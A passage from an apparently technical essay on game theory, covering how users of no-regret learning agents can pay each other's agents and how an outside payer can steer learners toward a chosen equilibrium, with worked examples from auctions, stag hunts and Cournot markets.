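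Another theorem does cover every kind of no-regret agent. It applies to two-player games with a single CCE, in pure strategies, where the Stackelberg outcome depends on who leads. In such a game, at least one user would earn more as the leader than in the equilibrium, and that user can become the leader just by fining its own agent.

### Two users and three

The condition for profitable payments does not protect the other users, because their comparative regret can be negative. For example, each of the two firms in the earlier Cournot market earns 0.028 without payments. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) works out what one firm can achieve when only that firm can make payments. With the costs in that market, it commits to producing 0.3. Its rival's best reply would then earn only 0.01, so a payment of just over 0.01 persuades the rival to produce nothing. The payer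 earns about 0.05 and the rival about 0.01, which is about a third of what the rival earned before.

But a rival that can make payments would not accept this, because it could cancel the payer's payments by matching them after every combination of actions. The agents would then face the original payoffs and return to the original outcome. Since either user can always do this, Kolumbus and colleagues conclude that in any equilibrium of a two-player payment-policy game, both users earn at least as much as without payments.

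With a third user, cancelling may be too expensive. Suppose agent 2 can take an action that costs user 2 one unit, benefits user 1 by four and harms user 3 by two. Without payments, agent 2 does not take it. User 1 offers to pay for the action, and user 3 offers to pay for agent 2 to refrain. User 3 will offer at most two, so user 1 wins by offering slightly more than three. Users 1 and 2 gain about one and two units, and user 3 loses two. User 3 cannot cancel a payment between the other two users, and outbidding user 1 would cost more than the harm. The seller in the auctions is in a similar position to user 3, but cannot make any offers.

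### How much depends on the cap

Jackson and Wilkie studied the same two stages long before anyone applied them to learning agents. Their players reason their way to an equilibrium and can promise payments without limit. In a two-player game, a player can therefore refund everything the other pays and make an offer of its own. So in any equilibrium where the players do not randomise their offers, each must earn at least its solo payoff, which is what it could get if it were the only player able to make payments.

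In the lopsided prisoner's dilemma, the solo payoffs are 5/3 and 2/3, which add up to 7/3, but the players' total payoff in the game is never more than 2. So without the cap on payments, no pair of fixed offers is an equilibrium. The pair described earlier is an equilibrium only because user 1 has already promised the maximum allowed payment. The same is true of the Cournot firms, since each can get 0.05 alone, or 0.1 in total, but they have at most 0.0625 to share.

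This also limits the reassuring result about two users. A user can cancel the other's policy only if it knows that policy. If the users choose their policies at random, the proof fails, so the result guarantees nothing in games that have only random equilibria.

The cap causes a different problem when both users promise the maximum payment. Suppose each promises to pay the other $M$ if its own agent cooperates, which acts as a fine on cooperation. Neither can then bribe the other's agent to cooperate, because refunding the fine would use up the full $M$ it is allowed to pay. Both agents defect, each user earns 1/3, and neither can do better by changing its policy alone. The model's assumption that indifferent users prefer not to promise payments would rule this case out. But it would also rule out the fine that protected user 1 in the first equilibrium, because that fine is never paid in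 the long run either.

Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the original game can survive in this way even without a cap, because when a fine is split among several rivals, refunding it is too expensive for any one of them. So agents may play exactly as before even where their users have good reason to start offering payments.

Payments also don't reliably bring about full cooperation. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two people decide whether to contribute to a public good. Both earn 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 and the other gains 4. If each offered the other 2 for contributing, it would be an equilibrium for both to contribute. But either person could earn more by instead promising to pay the other slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. The other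 person would then contribute alone, and the one who made the promise would earn nearly 3. If every payoff except the 4 were 1 higher, full cooperation could be an equilibrium, because each person would earn 3 from it and couldn't get more by paying the other to contribute alone.

### Learning what to pay

All these policies assume that users know each other's payoffs, but the second-price policy requires little more than knowing that one's own value is the highest. The first-price bribe depends on the rival's value, and a wrong guess can be costly. If user 1 offers 0.25 to a rival whose value is 0.2, the rival takes the money every time. User 1 then earns 0.75 per auction, less than the 0.8 it would have earned without paying.

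In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) object to both the knowledge required and the size of the policies. A full payment policy lists an amount for every combination of actions, and ten agents with 100 bids each have $10^{20}$ combinations. They propose a simpler rule for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with its neighbours. After each round, an agent pays each neighbour the difference between what it earned in their shared game and the least it could have earned there if the neighbour had acted differently. The neighbour's income then rises by as much as the payer's payoff does, so a learner that tries to raise its own income also raises the total.

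With this rule, agents that follow the gradient of their income reach a point where no single agent can raise the total by changing its own strategy, though a higher total may be possible. The guaranteed error falls only as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. Liu and colleagues simulated random games with up to 256 players and two learning algorithms. Payments raised the final total in 46 of 48 comparisons, by at most 9 per cent, and lowered it by about 1 per cent in the other two. The agents had to follow the payment rule, so the results show how such payments affect learning, but not whether self-interested users would choose to make them.

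In fact, users might not. Liu and colleagues' basic equilibrium rules out gains from withdrawing payments and gains from changing one's action, but not gains from doing both together. They give a game in which this matters:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

To keep the row player cooperating, the column player must pay it at least 0.4. But the column player can secure 0.5 by withdrawing its payments and defecting, so it will give up at most 0.1 net. The row player would therefore have to send back at least 0.3, but it will pay at most 0.2, because that is all it would lose if the column player defected. No set of payments meets all three conditions. Liu and colleagues solve the problem with a mediator who offers each player the payments and the required action as a single package.

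The policies of Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos solve it without a mediator. The row user promises to pay $M$ if its own agent defects, which leads that agent to cooperate. The column agent's best reply to cooperation is already to cooperate, so both users earn 0.6 and no money changes hands. Liu and colleagues' payments depend only on what the recipient does, so a user cannot fine its own agent in this way.

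Learners can also find the right payments by experiment when they don't know the payoffs. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies a hierarchy in which each learner's payoff depends on its own action and those of the learners directly below it. A learner can offer each learner directly below it a payment for taking one recommended action. The smallest offer that works is the difference between the subordinate's best payoff and its payoff from that action. Nobody knows this amount at first, so each learner waits until those below it have learned to respond well, and then tries different offers. In the long run, the average total payoff approaches the best possible. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) shows that an outside payer can also work out the payoffs of any no-regret agents from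 how they respond to payments.

Scheid and colleagues assume that no learner tries to manipulate the others. A subordinate that knew its superior was testing offers could reject the low ones to appear more expensive than it is.

### Keeping promises

Many of these results rely on a user's promise to pay if its own agent misbehaves. Jackson and Wilkie point out that a court might not enforce such a promise, because the other side gives nothing in return. They suggest that the user could avoid this problem by making the payment depend slightly on the other side's action. The user could also leave a deposit with a third party, who returns it only if the agent behaves as promised. Software could do the same automatically if it can observe the actions. Observing them may be difficult in a sealed-bid auction, where an agent has to prove it bid zero before it can collect the bribe.

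The policies also have to stay fixed long enough for the agents to learn, and large fines weaken the learning guarantees. In the second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, the theorem requires $M$ to be greater than 4, so agent 1's payoffs cover a range of about 5 instead of 1. With 101 possible bids, the multiplicative-weights bound on its regret is then about 0.21 after 10,000 auctions, nearly as much as the 0.27 that user 1 hopes to save. After a million auctions it is about 0.02. Real learning may be much faster, since an agent responds quickly to a fine of 4. But a rival that changed its policy every few thousand auctions could keep the agents from settling. Kolumbus and colleagues do not model how users arrive at their policies.

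Competition law restricts payments between rival firms, so a user who was caught might lose far more than it gained. The model leaves out this risk. A regulator that looked only at bids could easily miss the payments. In the first-price example, agent 1 has no regret whether or not one counts the bribe, because the bribe does not depend on its own bid. Agent 2, which receives the bribe, would appear to forgo 0.19 per auction if the regulator knew its value was 0.5. But the regulator would normally have to infer that value, and the method that picks the value with the least regret would put it close to zero, as if agent 2 hardly wanted the item.

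Kolumbus and colleagues cite blockchains as an example of existing payments between algorithms. The order in which a blockchain processes transactions affects who profits from them, so trading bots pay to have particular transactions processed first. The profit available from controlling the order is called maximal extractable value. The bots' payments are automatic, depend on what the recipient does, and are largely unregulated, although they support some trading strategies that would be illegal in traditional markets. The technology for such payments therefore exists, and bots use it when it is profitable. The incentives differ from those in the auctions, however, because paying for priority brings in money for whoever controls the order, while bidders who pay each other to bid zero reduce the seller's revenue.

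## Can an outside party pay learners to reach a chosen outcome?

Someone who does not play a game may still care how it turns out. A city may want commuters to spread out over its roads, and a seller may want bidders to bid their true values. Suppose this outside party (the payer) can promise money for actions it observes, but cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, work out what such promises cost when the players avoid dominated actions.

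In some games, an outside party can get the players to a chosen outcome by promising payments, and end up paying nothing. For example, suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Hare** | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Suppose the payer promises 1 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then earns 1 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting hare earns 0.6. Both hunters therefore choose stag, and the payer pays nothing because neither hunts stag alone.

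To bring about some other combination of actions $y$, the payer has to cover what each player could gain by leaving it. The lowest possible price is the cost formula from the previous section, with the sum now over every player:

$$\text{price}(y)=\sum_{j}\big[u_j^{BR}(y)-u_j(y)\big].$$

The price is zero exactly when $y$ is a Nash equilibrium. Keeping one hunter on stag and the other on hare would cost 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 per round. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earned each player 3 and a lone defector earned 5, sustaining cooperation would cost 2 per player per round.

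The players must trust the payer and must not collude. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two users earn 6 and 4 if one takes a fast server and the other a slow one, and 3 each if they share the fast one. The payer keeps them apart by promising 10 to the first user if both choose the fast server, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. If the users colluded, they could share the fast server and collect 16 in total instead of 10. The smaller promise in the stag hunt avoids this problem, since a lone stag hunter and a hare hunter would earn 1.6 together, less than the 2 they would earn if both hunted stag.

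### Learners collect on some of the promises

Learning agents have to try actions before they drop them, so the payer will sometimes have to pay. Suppose both hunters use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.01 and start with even odds. Without payments, hare earns 0.6 on average at first and stag only 0.5, so both agents end up hunting hare. With the promise, stag earns 0.4 more than hare in every round, and the odds of choosing hare shrink geometrically. Early on, one hunter often chooses stag while the other chooses hare, so the payer has to pay. The payer can expect to pay each hunter about 126 in total, including 121 in the first 1,000 rounds.

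Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask what a payer can achieve against every kind of low-regret agent. They call this problem steering, and the payer succeeds if the average payment per round and the average distance between actual play and the target both go to zero. The payer knows the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret, which is calculated from payoffs that include the payments.

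No fixed total budget is enough to steer learners to a chosen outcome. Suppose two hunters see each round's offers and both hunt hare whenever that is still an equilibrium under the offers. To upset that equilibrium, the payer must offer one of them more than 0.6 for hunting stag while the other hunts hare. In such a round, the hunters play that combination and take the money. A budget of 60 runs out in fewer than 100 such rounds, after which they hunt hare forever. They have no regret in the other rounds, so their average regret tends to zero. Zhang and colleagues add a waiting period at the start so that a single regret bound covers budgets of every size.

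These hunters are contrived, and a finite total payment was enough to steer the multiplicative-weights agents. But to guarantee the outcome for all low-regret agents, the payer must let total payments grow without bound, though they can grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

### A bonus and a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues' scheme for single-move games assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the target is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Each player who plays its target action receives a small bonus $\alpha$, plus 1 if any other player has left the target. The payment of 1 removes the risk of being the only one to cooperate, which players face in the stag hunt. The bonus then makes the target action better than any other by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do.

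The earlier bound for dominant actions now applies. If each of $m$ players has regret of at most $r$, each leaves the target in at most a fraction $r/\alpha$ of the rounds. Hence

$$\text{rounds off target}\le\frac{mr}{\alpha},\qquad \text{average payment per player}\le\alpha+\frac{(m-1)\,r}{\alpha}.$$

A large bonus is expensive, but the agents learn too slowly if it is small. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{mr}$ keeps both the share of rounds off target and the payment per player below $2\sqrt{mr}$, which is of the order of the square root of the average regret. Standard algorithms have average regret of order $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ rounds, so the bounds fall as $n^{-1/4}$, and halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. For two multiplicative-weights agents with two actions each, the guarantee after 10,000 rounds is weak, allowing up to 28 per cent of rounds off target and payments of up to 0.41 per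 player. After a million rounds the limits are about 8 per cent and 0.13.

The stag hunt needs no bonus, because stag is already better than hare by 0.4 once the promise is in place. A bonus matters when the target action is only as good as some alternatives, as in the second-price auction between the advertisers with values of 1 and 0.5, where the price stayed at about 0.27. Suppose the seller pays the low agent 0.022 whenever it bids exactly 0.5. If both agents have regret of at most 0.001, the low agent bids something else in less than 5 per cent of the auctions, and the seller keeps at least 0.45 per auction after paying the bonus.

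### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, a strategy also covers situations that never arise. If the payer can observe complete strategies, Zhang and colleagues obtain the same $n^{-1/4}$ rate. The problem is harder if the payer sees only the moves that players make.

They show why with a larger stag hunt, which has $m$ hunters and $m+1$ equally likely cases. In $m$ of the cases, a single hunter chooses alone, with a different hunter in each case. In the remaining case, all the hunters choose one after another, in an order with a random starting point. The hunters cannot tell which case they are in. A hunter who chooses alone earns 1/2 from hare and nothing from stag. When all the hunters choose, each earns 1 if everyone chooses stag, but the hunt ends with nothing for anyone as soon as one of them chooses hare.

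Suppose everyone is choosing hare. The payer could reward a hunter for choosing stag when alone, but it would have to keep paying this reward after everyone had switched to stag. It could otherwise pay only when the hunter is first in line, chooses stag, and the next hunter chooses hare. A hunter is first in line $m$ times less often than it is alone, so the payment would have to be at least $m/2$ to make up for the lost hares. For any fixed cap on a single payment, there is therefore a game with enough hunters that the payer cannot steer them to stag, even if they have no regret.

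Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the length of the game. The payer gives everyone a small bonus when all follow the target, and a large payment to those who followed it when somebody else did not. The average payment is then only guaranteed to fall as $n^{-1/8}$ over $n$ rounds, so halving the guaranteed level takes 256 times as many rounds. In experiments, though, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target in most of the benchmark games that Zhang and colleagues tried, including a simplified form of poker.

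### What advice adds

Some desirable outcomes require players to randomise or coordinate. One example is the equal mixture of the six untied combinations in the variant of rock-paper-scissors. Payments alone cannot always produce such a mixture. Zhang and colleagues give a game in which two players earn 1 for matching and −1 for not matching, and the target is for both to randomise evenly. Agents have no regret if they play a pure equilibrium of each round's game, payments included, whenever one exists. The payer must keep paying such agents to stop them from matching.

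The payer can solve this by giving the players advice, acting as the umpire of a correlated equilibrium. "Follow the advice" is then a single strategy in a larger game, and everyone following it is a pure equilibrium of that game. The payer can therefore use the same bonus and compensation. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already shown that a payer can bring about any correlated equilibrium at no cost when the players reason instead of learning.

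Other distributions require permanent payments. In the mixture of scissors–paper and paper–scissors, which is only a coarse correlated equilibrium, the player told "paper" would gain 2 by playing rock, so the payer has to match that gain in every round. In general, the lowest long-run cost of sustaining a distribution with advice is the sum of the players' swap regrets in it, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. If the distribution is a single combination of actions, this sum is the earlier price formula.

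In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for two investors who do not know whether conditions are good or bad. Vanishing payments cannot always get both to invest, even if the payer also sends signals about the conditions, so some targets need a constant payment per round. Informing the investors once before play begins can speed up learning, but only by a constant factor.

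### When the payer does not know the payoffs

The seller who paid for bids of 0.5 had to know the low bidder's value. A payer who doesn't know an agent's values could try to learn about them by varying its offers. Suppose an agent has two actions worth 0.7 and 0.3. If the payer raises its offer for the second action, the agent should start to switch when the offer reaches 0.4, which is the gap between the two values.

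However, a learning agent also responds to past offers. If the payer offers 0.75 for 256 rounds, the second action builds up a lead of about 90 in total payoff. If the offer then drops to 0.25, the second action is worth 0.15 less per round than the first, but an agent that follows total past payoffs keeps choosing it for about 600 more rounds, and the payer would wrongly conclude that 0.25 was enough.

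*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by turning the inquiry into a zero-sum game. The payer starts by offering 1 for each action. After each round it lowers the offer for the action the agent played and raises the others, keeping the average offer at 1. The payer in effect minimises the agent's income while the agent maximises it. Both have low regret, so their average strategies approach an equilibrium in which the offers cancel the differences between the actions' payoffs. In the example, the average offers approach 0.8 and 1.2, which bring both actions to 1.5 and from which the payer can infer the gap of 0.4. The payer can learn only the differences between payoffs, because adding the same amount to every action's payoff doesn't change either player's regret.

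With several agents, the payer studies one at a time and pays the others 2 for holding a given combination of actions. It also sends each agent a signal showing whether it is being studied. Without the signal, an agent could build up very negative regret before its turn, and low regret would then not constrain its behaviour for a long time.

Learning every payoff to within $\epsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. No method can improve on this dependence on $\epsilon$, because an agent can act as if its payoffs were slightly different and still have low regret. The number of rounds also grows with the number of action combinations, and total payments are of the same order as the number of rounds.

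Once it knows the payoffs, the payer can choose the outcome that leaves it best off after payments, including permanent ones. Its average result comes within order $n^{-1/4}$ of the best possible. It cannot guarantee itself more, because agents with low swap regret for each signal would limit it to that level.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to testing offers, but the payer gives the agents a new signal for each test so that they start learning from scratch. In the example, the payer would first test offers of 0.25 and 0.75 for the second action. An agent whose total regret after $n$ rounds is at most $\sqrt n$ must accept the higher offer in more than three quarters of 256 rounds, from which the payer can infer that the gap is at most 0.83. The payer then repeats the tests within the narrower range.

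This needs fewer rounds when there are many combinations, but the number can still be large. For two agents with 100 actions each and an accuracy of 0.01, the bound is about 800 million rounds, ignoring constants. An auction should need far fewer, since a single unknown value determines all of a bidder's payoffs.

Yorulmaz and Başar's method also works in games with several moves when the payer sees only the moves made. Combined with steering, it brings play to the payer's preferred equilibrium. The distance from that equilibrium falls as $n^{-1/4}$ and average payments fall as $n^{-1/8}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier work on steering had left open whether a payer who sees only the moves made could find the best equilibrium while steering towards it.

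### Is low regret enough?

If agents have low external regret, an outside party can pay them to reach a pure Nash equilibrium of a known single-move game. The agents need not be mean-based or have low swap regret, and there is no need to assume that their play converges. The payer needs to know how low the agents' regret is to set the bonus.

Steering with advice requires the stronger assumption that agents have low regret against strategies that use the recommendations. An agent can have low regret against every fixed action even if it would have done better by following its recommendations. A bidding program that cannot read messages does not meet this condition. The methods for learning several agents' payoffs assume low regret separately for each signal. Yorulmaz and Başar make the stronger assumption that an agent keeps a separate learning record for each signal, so it starts learning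 again when it receives an unfamiliar one. A designer could build an agent this way, but there is no reason for an agent built for an ordinary market to work like this.

None of these conditions ensures that users report their payoffs honestly. Suppose one hunter's user tells its agent that a share in a stag is worth 0.3 when it is really worth 1. The agent will then prefer hare by 0.3 even when the other hunter chooses stag. A payer that infers payoffs from behaviour will learn the false figure. If stag hunts are valuable enough to the payer, it will pay this agent slightly more than 0.3 in every round, and the user will earn about 1.3 instead of 1. The theorems still hold, but the payer keeps paying indefinitely for an outcome that would have cost almost nothing in the long run if the user had been honest.
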